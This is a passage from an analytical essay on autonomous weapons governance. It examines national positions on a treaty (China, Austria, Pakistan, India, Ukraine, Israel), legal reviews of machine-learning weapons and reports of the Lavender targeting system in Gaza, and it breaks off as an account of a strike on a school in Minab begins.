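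Neither government seems to have published a text that would show which version is right. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their published accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding would be considerably more credible if China published a matching account.

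Xi himself called for human control of AI at the White House in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He repeated the call in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But both appeals seem to have been about AI in general, and a leader can worry about losing control of AI without objecting to a drone that selects its own targets.

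The two governments can now work out the details of the presidents' understanding in a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they set it up in September and that it was to meet by November. Xi and Trump are also due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their understanding is oral and undefined, which makes it a poor substitute for a binding treaty. So far it has been most useful to American diplomats. In Geneva, according to Bot Mutiny, they cited the presidents' discussion of human control while remaining reluctant to accept such a treaty.

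### What outsiders can see of Chinese plans

Some of the best public evidence comes from procurement requests, in which part of the military describes a product or service it wants so that suppliers can bid. According to Hiebert, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed thousands of requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had issued since 2022. They found that the PLA was prototyping AI to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles, respond to cyberattacks, track ships, and "identify and strike targets on land, at sea, and in space".

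The study is strong evidence of what the PLA wants, because the PLA writes these documents to obtain equipment, not to impress diplomats. They show that it wants AI in nearly every part of warfare. They are weaker evidence of what it has, since suppliers can fail to deliver and prototypes can perform poorly. The PLA presumably also keeps its most sensitive orders out of public view.

The requests are even weaker evidence about ethics. Software that helps to "identify and strike" a target may only support an officer's decision, or it may make the decision itself. Which it does could depend on orders that suppliers don't need to see. American procurement documents would also show a military seeking AI for nearly everything, and few people would take that alone as proof that the Pentagon has no ethical limits. Researchers could learn more by searching the Chinese requests for safety features,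 such as a way to recall a weapon or tests of how it responds to civilians. Finding them would suggest that at least some people in the PLA take China's own "acceptable" standard seriously.

The CSET researchers suggest that distrust of the officer corps partly motivates this automation. Hiebert writes that Xi's anti-corruption campaign has removed more than half of the PLA's top officers since 2022. Leaders who don't trust their generals may like machines that follow orders. But they may also dislike any weapon that acts without instructions, since the Communist Party insists on controlling the army and a self-targeting drone is hard to control from Beijing. The purge is consistent with both attitudes. It also makes officers' public statements less useful as evidence, because an officer who has seen his superiors removed is unlikely to criticise a favoured weapons programme openly.

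Chinese military writing mostly treats greater autonomy as inevitable. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Kania's 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* described Chinese strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. In 2018 Zeng Yi, an executive at a large state arms company, predicted that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields, as Gregory Allen reported in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). Predicting such warfare doesn't mean welcoming it, and Zeng also had a commercial interest because his company sold weapons.

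State television is even less useful. Hiebert mentions a July 2025 broadcast of armed robot dogs in combat drills and a computer rendering of an orbiting autonomous mothership that does not exist. Both show how China's leaders want the PLA to look.

### The claim that rivals have fewer scruples

American officials have often suggested that China and Russia will let machines do more of the killing because they have fewer qualms about it. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Asked about AI ethics at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in 2023, Richard Moore, a three-star air force general, said that American society had a "moral compass" and added, "Not everybody does." NSPM-11, Trump's 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, makes a similar accusation about human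 oversight.

The most careful version is in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Work was his deputy. The commission found "little evidence" that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures to ensure that autonomous weapons were responsibly designed and lawfully used. It opposed a global ban, partly because it expected Russian or Chinese promises to be empty.

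The commission's finding is about procedures and evidence, whereas Moore's remark is about character. The finding is fair but limited. The PLA publishes nothing comparable to the Pentagon's directive, even though China has joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions and so has a legal duty to review new weapons. The lack of published procedures doesn't prove that none exist. The commission also compared Chinese procedures that outsiders couldn't see with American procedures on paper, and two years before it reported, the Pentagon had said that no weapon had yet needed its senior review.

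The claim that rivals have no scruples is also convenient for those who make it, because it makes restraint look naive and implies that the United States has to build weapons it would prefer not to build. Chinese officials can use the same argument to justify relaxing their own scruples, by pointing to an American defense secretary who prefers "maximum lethality" to "tepid legality".

*Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2023) gives the claim little support. It compares how China, Russia and the United States pursue these technologies and what they say about them in Geneva. Bode and colleagues found that the three approach regulation differently, which makes consensus hard, but that all three are developing weapons with autonomous and AI-based features. They worry less about any one country's character than about what armies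 do with the weapons they already have. Without agreed rules, they argue, those practices will gradually settle how much human control counts as normal.

By that standard, China is the hardest of the three to judge. Russia has used AI-guided drones in Ukraine, and the United States has used AI for targeting in Iran, so outsiders can compare their conduct with their promises. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, which leaves almost no conduct with autonomous weapons to compare. The CSET study is newer than the comparison by Bode and colleagues and adds a good deal about Chinese ambitions, but it does not fill this gap.

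### Chinese writing about control and responsibility

Chinese officers and scholars do write about these concerns, which is a further problem for Moore's version. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, found it encouraging that Chinese military researchers had begun to debate safety, law and ethics. But she doubted that China would accept real constraints, and worried that the PLA might rush unreliable weapons into service.

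In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles that defence experts published between 2017 and 2022. The experts were much less confident than the slogans about intelligent warfare suggest. They saw serious problems with military data, testing and networks, doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for some military uses, and feared that the systems could escalate a crisis. The *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, has also argued that AI should assist commanders without replacing them.

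China's civilian ethical norms for AI, published by a government advisory committee in September 2021, state that people must be able to suspend an AI system at any time and that humans bear ultimate responsibility for it. Eleven months later, the working paper on weapons used almost the same test for "acceptable" systems. So diplomats probably didn't invent the test for Geneva, although the norms are not binding on the PLA.

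Most of this concern is about losing control. An officer who fears that his drones will misfire or start an unwanted war has a strong reason for caution, but he need not believe that a machine wrongs the enemy soldier it kills. The Chinese material contains less evidence of that belief and mentions dignity mainly in a general phrase about mankind. The Pentagon's directive also contains little evidence of it. Fear of losing control could still support quite strict limits, since an army that fears accidents has its own reasons to want a way to stop its weapons.

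Published concern may be insincere. The Party controls the military press, and PLA doctrine treats law and public opinion as fields of struggle, so an article on the ethics of AI may be meant to reassure foreigners. This is a good reason to doubt China's UN papers, but a weaker reason to doubt Chinese-language technical journals, where writers were telling their own side that the equipment might not work. Even sincere writers, though, may have no influence on what the PLA builds.

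The sceptic's best point is that China's promises are harder to check after they are published. Outsiders also struggle to check American promises, but Congress demands reports, journalists find former officials who will talk, and Anthropic was able to take the Pentagon to court and win one of its two cases. A Chinese AI company that refused the PLA's terms would have no comparable way to fight back in public. The two countries therefore differ in who can check the military, but this does not show what Chinese commanders think is right.

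Exports may offer a way around the secrecy. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out lethal strikes. Advertisements exaggerate, but a buyer, or an enemy who shoots a drone down, could take it apart and check whether it has a working means for a person to suspend it at any time. If Chinese exporters sell weapons without one, China is approving weapons for other armies that fall outside its own working paper's definition of acceptable.

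## Austria, Pakistan, India and Ukraine: threat, weapons programmes and support for a treaty

The United States, Russia and China all have large armies and arms industries, so it is hard to tell whether they resist a treaty because of their ethical beliefs or to protect their weapons. Austria, Pakistan, India and Ukraine differ more from one another in the threats they face and in their weapons programmes. Austria has no serious enemy and would give up almost nothing under a treaty, and it leads the campaign for one. Pakistan also wants a treaty, although its rival India is much stronger and has mostly resisted one. Ukraine is fighting for survival with drones that it wants to make more autonomous, yet in November 2026 it was reportedly open to a protocol.

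Governments that resist rules can say that moral concern is easy for countries without the weapons, while campaigners can say that this resistance is only self-interest. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported a version of the campaigners' argument in May 2025, writing that military powers feared rules would dull the technology's "battlefield advantages".

### Austria: a campaign with little to lose

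Austria has been neutral by law since 1955 and is not in NATO, but all its neighbours except Switzerland and Liechtenstein are. An invader would have to cross NATO territory to reach it.

Austria was campaigning for a treaty before it began sponsoring General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW negotiate a binding instrument. In April 2024 Austria hosted a large conference on the subject in Vienna, where Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg spoke of this generation's "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the work on the first atomic bomb. He said that the decision about who lives and who dies should stay with humans, which is the objection from dignity.

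Austrian diplomats have since taken the argument to audiences outside arms control. At a panel of diplomats, technologists and campaigners, Ambassador Gregor Schusterschitz called for binding rules by 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Austria's outreach also included a 2025 session for internet-policy specialists, described in Digital Watch's *Pre 10*.

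In October 2026 Austria and six other states proposed that the CCW negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, notes that the proposal contained no specific prohibitions and would have built on the experts' text. The seven states were therefore pressing for a treaty and a deadline, but left the treaty's contents to the negotiators.

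Austria has some relevant technology. In 2024 it ordered 36 Skyranger gun turrets to shoot down drones, and the Vienna company Schiebel exports unmanned helicopters, mainly for surveillance. Even the ICRC's fairly strict proposal would not ban guns that fire at incoming drones. The foreign ministry has run Austria's campaign for a treaty, and the army has had little reason to object.

### Pakistan: the first call for a ban

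Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in a debate at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. American drones had been killing people in its border regions since 2004, which probably influenced its view. Those drones had human pilots, but Pakistan had already experienced attacks by a country that risked none of its own soldiers. In the CCW talks that followed, its diplomats argued that machines have no compassion or intuition and that such weapons would make it easier to go to war.

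Pakistan's position has been steady. In 2023 it submitted its own proposal for a legal instrument to the expert group, and in September 2025 it was among the 42 CCW parties on whose behalf Brazil spoke. Austria was also in that group, but India and Ukraine were not.

At the expert group's session in March 2026, some delegations objected to references to human control because the words do not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards can meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words are already there (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan also holds that the law implicitly requires human control. The two arguments are broadly compatible, because a treaty would spell out the duty if it already exists, and Pakistan thinks states should create it if it does not.

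Pakistan faces a military threat from India. SIPRI estimates that in 2024 India spent about $86 billion on its military and Pakistan about $10 billion. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days, and both used drones. India said Pakistan had sent between 300 and 400 drones across the border in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian Harops, IAI's successor to the Harpy.

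That September, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the UN Security Council that autonomous munitions had been used in the fighting, according to Particle.news' *Security Council Presses Human Control Over AI Weapons as Guterres Urges Ban*. He called for a ban on military uses of AI that lack meaningful human control. His claim about the fighting is plausible but hard to check. A Harop can home in on radar signals by itself, or an operator can steer it with a camera, and the wreckage looks much the same either way. India announced that it had hit Pakistani air-defence radars, the kind of target the autonomous mode is meant for, but that does not show which mode its crews used.

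Pakistan also builds armed drones and buys others from China and Türkiye, and it set up an air force centre for AI in 2020. It has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive. It signed the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions but never ratified it, so that treaty does not oblige it to review new weapons. The army dominates security policy. Pakistan's diplomats argue for the ban in Geneva, but the armed forces choose the weapons, and outsiders cannot see whether the diplomats' position affects those choices.

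### How India moved from no to yes

The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records that India was one of only five states to oppose the first resolution when the First Committee voted on it in November 2023. India says it voted in favour two years later.

| First Committee vote | India | What the draft provided for |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Against | A report by the Secretary-General |
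| November 2024 | Abstained | Informal talks in New York |
| November 2025 | In favour | No new talks; a call for the CCW's experts to finish their draft |
| October 2026 | Not against | A call for the CCW to advance to negotiations |

India's vote in 2026 is less clear. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Nine states abstained. India may have abstained, voted yes or been absent. A yes would be significant because this was the first of the four drafts to call for negotiations outright.

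The change up to 2025 was at least as much in the text as in India's position. Explaining its 2024 abstention, India (2024) complained that parallel processes duplicated the work in Geneva. It also voted against a paragraph that brought in "contentious concepts" and another that mentioned human rights law and international criminal law. A year later there were no New York talks to object to, and India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and abstained on just one paragraph, about human rights law.

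Austria and its co-sponsors thus seem to have won India's vote partly by asking for less. But India went from opposing to abstaining in 2024, even though that draft included the talks it disliked, so its own position must also have shifted a little.

Explaining its vote on the separate resolution on military AI, India (2025) stated that it accepts no obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, only those under humanitarian law. This affects the ethical debate because advocates of the objection from dignity often put it in human rights terms. Humanitarian law offers less support for the objection, because it allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters and mainly regulates how they do so.

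### Military necessity and long borders

India repeats the phrase "a balance between military necessity and humanitarian imperatives" in almost identical words from year to year. This is moral language, but India is treating humanitarian concerns as something to weigh against military need. Someone who thinks a machine should never choose a human target would not accept any military need as a justification.

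India's government has considered the risks of autonomous weapons. In the CCW's early talks, in the mid-2010s, it warned that these weapons could widen the technological gap between states, and that a country might resort to force more readily if it expected to lose fewer soldiers. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the expert group in its first two years, when the group drafted most of its guiding principles.

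India's policy on landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons, is a good guide to how it might treat newer ones. India says it supports a world without anti-personnel mines, but it has not joined the treaty that bans them. It wants effective and affordable alternatives first, and it cites the defence needs of states with long borders. It does accept the CCW's protocol on mines, has made its own mines detectable and has stopped exporting them. If India treats autonomous weapons the same way, it will accept restrictions on how armies use them long before it accepts a ban. One plausible alternative to a minefield, however, is a border system of sensors and armed drones, which could itself be an autonomous weapon.

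India faces a threat from China as well as Pakistan. India and China fought a deadly border clash in 2020, and China spends several times as much on its military as India does. In an explanation of vote on conventional arms control, India (2024) rejected the idea of a regional balance of defence capabilities on the grounds that states' security concerns "extend beyond narrowly defined regions". A ban that Pakistan joined and China ignored would leave India worse off.

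India buys and builds weapons with considerable autonomy. It operates Harpys and Harops, and Indian companies make loitering munitions and drone swarms. After a government task force reported in 2018, India created a Defence AI Council to direct military work on AI. In October 2024 its top general launched a framework for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy, with principles such as reliability, safety and transparency. These principles suggest concern about machines that malfunction. But India does not publish who must approve an autonomous weapon, and it never joined the Additional Protocol that requires legal reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether India has ever rejected a system under the framework.

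### Identify, select and engage

India's main argument about the definition of an autonomous weapon is that it should cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target. Japan and Singapore also want this, while most states would include any weapon that selects and engages a target.

Identifying means working out what something is, such as whether it is a tank or a tractor. Selecting means choosing this tank over the others, and engaging means attacking it. Bruun and colleagues report two reasons for the addition. A weapon must identify an object before it can select it, and identification is essential to the legal duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. These states fear that without the word, the talks would spread to weapons outside the group's mandate, such as guided missiles.

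New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain replied that selection already includes identification, so the extra word could only narrow the definition.

India's first reason for adding the word "identify" helps its critics. If a weapon cannot select a target without identifying it, every weapon that selects also identifies, and the added word excludes nothing. The word has an effect only if some weapons select without identifying, which India's reason rules out.

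The two-function definition already leaves out ordinary guided missiles, because a pilot who locks a missile onto a particular aircraft and fires has selected the target. A harder case is an anti-ship missile that flies towards a convoy the crew has identified as hostile and selects one ship when it arrives. India's wording might exclude this missile, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so, since a person has judged that everything in the convoy is a lawful target.

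India's definition would also exclude much more worrying weapons from the treaty. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it without identifying them, and a drone that attacked anything warm would not identify its targets in any serious sense either. The drone's makers could therefore argue that the treaty does not cover it because it is so indiscriminate. India could answer, correctly, that humanitarian law already forbids such a drone and that mines have their own protocol. But a treaty on autonomous weapons that left out the crudest ones would still be odd.

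How much India's definition covers also depends on what counts as identification. A Harop in its radar-homing mode compares a signal with stored examples. If a match is enough, the Harop identifies its target and the definition covers it. If identification means establishing that the object is a lawful target in the circumstances, it is doubtful that any existing weapon does this, and the definition would cover almost nothing. Negotiators would have to settle this before anyone could say how much India's wording protects its own arsenal.

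India also has reservations about "context-appropriate human control and judgment". It has asked whether the phrase would require control at every stage, from design to deployment to use. The question is fair, because an engineer and a commander control different things. But a treaty could answer it in a paragraph, and a government that wanted the treaty would probably propose the wording.

### Ukraine: autonomy as a war aim

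On 1 June 2025, 117 Ukrainian drones attacked long-range bomber bases deep inside Russia. People chose the targets, but once a drone had locked on, it could finish the attack without a link to its operator, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. The drones were therefore similar to Russia's Lancet and were not autonomous weapons.

Ukraine wants its weapons to be more autonomous. Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, told the *Guardian*, "We strive for full autonomy." He became defence minister in January 2026, which put him in charge of the army's equipment. Some Ukrainian drones may already be fully autonomous. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported a claim by the Ukrainian company Saker that its drones had carried out small-scale attacks without human oversight. As with Russia's V2U, the claim is hard to verify, and Saker, as the manufacturer, has reason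 to exaggerate.

The official bodies that steer this work in Ukraine are designed to move quickly. Brave1, a government platform founded in 2023, connects developers with army units and funds promising designs. Drone units earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange them for new equipment. The scheme quickly shows which drones work, but it does not obviously reward a unit for holding fire. Ukraine has joined the first Additional Protocol, so it must review the legality of new weapons. It has not said publicly how it reviews drones that change every few weeks.

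Ukraine's moral case for autonomy is mostly about self-defence. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack without that link may save people who would otherwise have to get closer to the target. The government has said much less about whether a machine should choose a human target. It has endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, which is not binding.

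In 2024 Ukraine abstained on the UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Ukrainian votes on disarmament often seem to reflect who is behind a text. In December 2025, for example, Ukraine, Israel and the United States were the only states to oppose a resolution on transparency in outer space, a subject Russia has long promoted, according to the UN voting record. Russia opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons, so Ukraine could easily have voted against Moscow by supporting it. Its abstention therefore suggests that it was worried about its own drones. In 2025 Ukraine neither opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons nor abstained.

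The evidence that Ukraine was open to a protocol in November 2026 is weak. Bot Mutiny, summarising the *Guardian*, lists "European and NATO states, including Ukraine" among those that expressed support or willingness. It also says that Britain, France and Germany resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. "Willingness" must therefore be a loose term, and Ukraine's position could have been anything from wanting a treaty to not wanting to block one.

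If Ukraine did mean it, several reasons are possible. It depends on European governments, many of which want negotiations. It has also reported civilian deaths from Russia's self-targeting drones, which gives it a reason to want rules that Russia would have to break openly. As far as outsiders can tell, most of Ukraine's own drones still attack targets that people have chosen, so a two-tier treaty might restrict them very little. And Ukraine, like China, could sound open to a treaty at little risk while Russia was objecting. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants, would test Ukraine's support far more, because it would forbid the drones a short-handed army would most like to have, those that hunt enemy infantry by themselves.

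### Is concern cheap for states without the weapons?

The suspicion fits Austria reasonably well. Austria would give up almost nothing under a treaty and would gain diplomatic standing by achieving one. Other countries' armies also stand between it and any invader. Its position might be different if Russian troops were on its border. Poland, which borders Russia, was still abstaining in December 2025.

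Austria's support for a treaty may be sincere, but because Austria has little to lose, that support tells us little about how strongly it holds its ethical view. Its record on cluster munitions is better evidence, because there it did have something to lose. It owned these weapons, banned them by national law in 2007, before the international treaty existed, and had destroyed its stock by the end of 2010. They were probably not vital to its defence, but giving them up was a greater sacrifice than making a speech. Having little to lose also doesn't explain why Austria leads the effort for a treaty on autonomous weapons, since dozens of countries have equally little at stake and most of them only vote in favour.

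The argument is about Austria's motives and does not address the objection from dignity. Whether a country has autonomous weapons does not determine whether it is right about them.

Pakistan supports a ban even though it faces a more powerful army in India, fights with drones and would have to give up weapons that could help offset India's numbers. A ban may still serve Pakistan's interests, because if it bound both countries it would hold back India, which has more money and better access to Israeli technology.

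Pakistan's record on other treaties supports this reading. Like India, it has stayed out of the ban on anti-personnel mines, which both armies laid along their border in 2001 and 2002. Since 2009 it has also blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear bombs, because it fears that India's larger stocks would leave it permanently behind. Pakistan appears to favour limits that would hold India back and oppose those that would preserve India's lead. Its 2013 call for a ban is harder to explain this way, since American drones were then the more pressing problem. Pakistan may well have both believed its moral argument and found it useful.

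### Is resistance only self-interest?

Of the four states, India best fits the suspicion that governments' ethical positions only serve their interests. It has weapons to protect, it prefers a forum in which it has a veto, and its definition of autonomous weapons might exclude some that it owns. Its policy on mines is to give them up once something else can do the job. Even so, "only" is too strong. India raised ethical concerns in the early talks, voted yes when the sponsors met its objections, and reasonably fears being bound by rules that China ignores. Protecting its own population is also in a state's interest, and few people would call that immoral.

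Ukraine should be an even clearer case of military need shaping a state's position, because it needs autonomous weapons more urgently than the other three states. Its abstention in 2024 fits that explanation, but its reported openness to a treaty in 2026 does not, since the war was still going on and its need for autonomous drones had, if anything, grown. Either Ukraine cares about something besides its immediate military needs, or it judged that openness carried no risk while Russia had a veto.

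Self-interest can therefore lead a government to support a treaty as well as resist one, so it is a poor guide to which governments care about the ethics of autonomous weapons. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW, where no government could veto it, would be a better test. Austria would almost certainly sign. Ukraine would have to decide whether to accept limits that did not bind Russia. Pakistan would face the same choice about India, and its record on mines suggests that it would wait for India to sign first.

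## Secret weapon reviews and targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Governments that see no need for a treaty often point out that their lawyers already check new weapons. The results are almost always secret, and so is how armies' targeting software works. Leaks and outside investigators have exposed part of how such software works in practice in Gaza and Iran.

### The duty to review new weapons

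Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers usually judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, since people can misuse almost anything. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects. They may approve it, reject it or approve it with conditions, such as a rule against using it in towns.

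More than 170 states, including Russia, China, Ukraine and Britain, have joined the Protocol and so have this duty. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not joined. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, before the Protocol existed, and Israel says it conducts reviews too. The ICRC argues that every state must review its weapons, whether or not it has joined, because an army cannot obey the law of war without knowing what its weapons do.

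Far fewer states seem to conduct these reviews in practice. Researchers have identified formal procedures in only about 20 to 30 countries. The others may review weapons case by case, rely on the seller's assurances or do nothing, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Article 36 does not require a state to publish a review or even to confirm that one took place. A few governments, including those of Britain and Australia, have described their procedures, but they rarely release results. A review describes a weapon's limitations, which would be useful to an enemy. It is also legal advice and may reveal how a government interprets a disputed rule.

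It is unclear whether the duty covers software that recommends targets. Such software is not a weapon, though a lawyer could reasonably call it a "means or method of warfare". A government could therefore review every missile it buys without reviewing the software that helps choose the targets.

### Reviewing a weapon that learns from data

An army might want to buy a drone that recognises tanks with a camera and attacks them without human approval. No treaty bans such a drone and its warhead is ordinary, so the weapon review would depend mostly on whether the drone can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

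With older software, a reviewer could at least read the rule that defined a tank. With machine learning, developers show the software thousands of labelled pictures and it adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule, so the reviewer has to rely on tests. Suppose that the manufacturer shows the drone 300 tractors and it doesn't mistake any of them for a tank. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. After *n* trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*:

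3 ÷ 300 = 1%.

How serious a 1% error rate is depends on where the army uses the drone. Assume that the true rate is 1%, that the drone recognises 95% of tanks, and that it examines every vehicle in its area once.

| Area | Tanks | Tractors | Expected attacks on tanks | Expected attacks on tractors | Share of attacks that hit tractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert front | 100 | 10 | 95 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
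| Farmland | 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |

The same drone, with the same test results, would distinguish military targets from civilian objects fairly well in the desert but terribly among farms, so a reviewer who approves it "for use against tanks" has not answered the legal question.

Even the 1% holds only if the battlefield resembles the test. A drone tested on clean tractors in summer may misidentify a muddy one towing a long pipe through snow. The enemy will also try to fool it with decoys and disguises. More testing helps only with the conditions that testers think to include.

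Three months later, the developers retrain the drone's software on pictures from the front. It gets better at spotting camouflaged tanks but may get worse at recognising tractors, because retraining can change how the software responds to everything. The safe course is to test it again, but states have not agreed on how large a change makes a weapon "new" under Article 36. A review that takes months could not keep up with an army that updates its drones every few weeks, as Ukraine does.

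A weapon that keeps learning while in use is the extreme case. Lundgren and Wood think it almost certainly could not go through the testing an army needs before fielding it, because it could rewrite itself after the test. If they are right, no honest review could approve a weapon with the fifth characteristic on China's list, the ability to learn beyond human expectations.

A careful reviewer can often conclude only that a weapon is lawful in specific places, against specific targets, and with a specific version of its software. A government that announces just that a weapon has "passed legal review" leaves out these conditions, which are the most useful part of the review.

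### Two black boxes

In *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Deeks (2025) describes two obstacles to oversight that compound each other. Engineers call an AI system a black box when its users, and even its programmers, cannot see how it reached a result. National security agencies are also black boxes, because secrecy keeps the public, and often legislators and judges, from seeing how they make decisions. When an agency uses such a system, outsiders cannot see how the agency decides, and even its own officials cannot fully see how the software reached its result.

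*The Double Black Box*, an essay Deeks wrote for Just Security before the book, explains how this makes oversight harder. If nobody can say why the software recommended an action, it is harder to find out whether an agency broke the law. It is also harder to decide who was at fault, because an official can blame the software. She adds that even well-meaning officials who work in secret can become sloppy or fall into groupthink, with nobody from outside to correct them.

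Some of the most important questions about targeting software can be answered without understanding its inner workings. These include how old the data was, how long an officer looked at the recommendation, and how often the system was wrong when someone checked. A military that keeps records can answer all of them even if its engineers cannot explain a single output, so calling the AI a black box is a poor excuse for withholding the answers.

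Militaries also have good reasons for secrecy. An enemy who knew which features the software uses to identify targets could hide tanks from it or trick it into attacking an ambulance. The enemy could also learn from published test results what weather makes the weapon fail. Training images can reveal how much a satellite can capture, and intercepted calls can reveal whose phone an agency has tapped. Allies share intelligence on condition that it stays secret.

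These reasons justify hiding code, data and performance figures, but hardly justify hiding how many weapons a government has reviewed and how many it rejected. They also do little to justify withholding an entire inquiry into a past strike, because officials can remove the passages that would expose a source.

### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System, the best-known targeting software of recent years, are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, and people approved the strikes. The cases are still relevant to autonomous weapons because the same institutions would approve and use such weapons, and because a person who approves a strike without really checking it adds little human judgment.

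In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*. The officers said that the Lavender software gave most people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army approved its widespread use about two weeks into the war, after a check of several hundred names found it was right about 90% of the time.

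From then on, some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. One described his role as a "stamp of approval". The officers also said that the army often bombed suspects at home and was at times willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

If their figures are right, simple arithmetic shows the scale:

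- 37,000 names × 10% wrong = 3,700 people wrongly marked;
- 37,000 names × 20 seconds = about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one officer.

The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the 3,700 is not a count of deaths. The figure could also be too low. One officer said the developers had trained the software partly on civil defence workers, whom the law normally protects as civilians. A system trained that way could be 90% accurate by a definition of "militant" that was too broad.

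How little time is spent on each name is more worrying than the error rate. Checking that the target is a man would catch a mistaken identification if a suspect had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to a male cousin.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

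The two accounts agree that Lavender exists and that analysts used it to find targets. They differ on what it produced and how seriously people checked its output. The military could have the rule and the officers could still be telling the truth, if officers under pressure ignored it. But a likelihood score for each person is very hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist.

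Outsiders have not been able to settle this. The officers are anonymous, and six people cannot show what was typical across an army. No independent investigator has published an examination of the software, its training data or its records. The public does not know how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, how many of those were civilians, or whether military lawyers ever reviewed Lavender. Still, the officers gave similar details and described their own conduct unflatteringly, so their testimony is fairly good evidence of how some units worked in the first weeks of the war, though much weaker evidence of the totals.

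### Israel's case against a treaty

Lavender cannot be the reason Israel opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the treaty would not cover Lavender. Israel's public reasons resemble the American ones. Its diplomats have argued in Geneva that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, that autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians, and that states should not restrict a technology before they understand it. They prefer the CCW to other forums because it includes the main military powers, decides by consensus and weighs military needs alongside humanitarian ones.

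Israel has still taken part in the drafting. It insisted on the word "lethal" in the 2025 talks but was initially open to an ICRC suggestion not to exclude weapons without lethal effects, according to Bruun and colleagues. Like India, it had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Three months after the last of those sessions, it voted against the General Assembly's resolution.

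Israel also has other motives for its reluctance to accept limits. Its companies export the Harpy and similar weapons, it depends on missile defences that have seconds to react, and it has enemies that would probably ignore a treaty. The concern about enemies probably matters more than missile defence, which even the ICRC's proposal would allow. Israel has also stayed out of the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, so its reluctance is not specific to AI.

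The weak point in Israel's case is its claim that existing law is enough, because that depends on whether its forces follow the law. The dispute over Lavender is about whether they did, and the evidence that could resolve it is in the military's files.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

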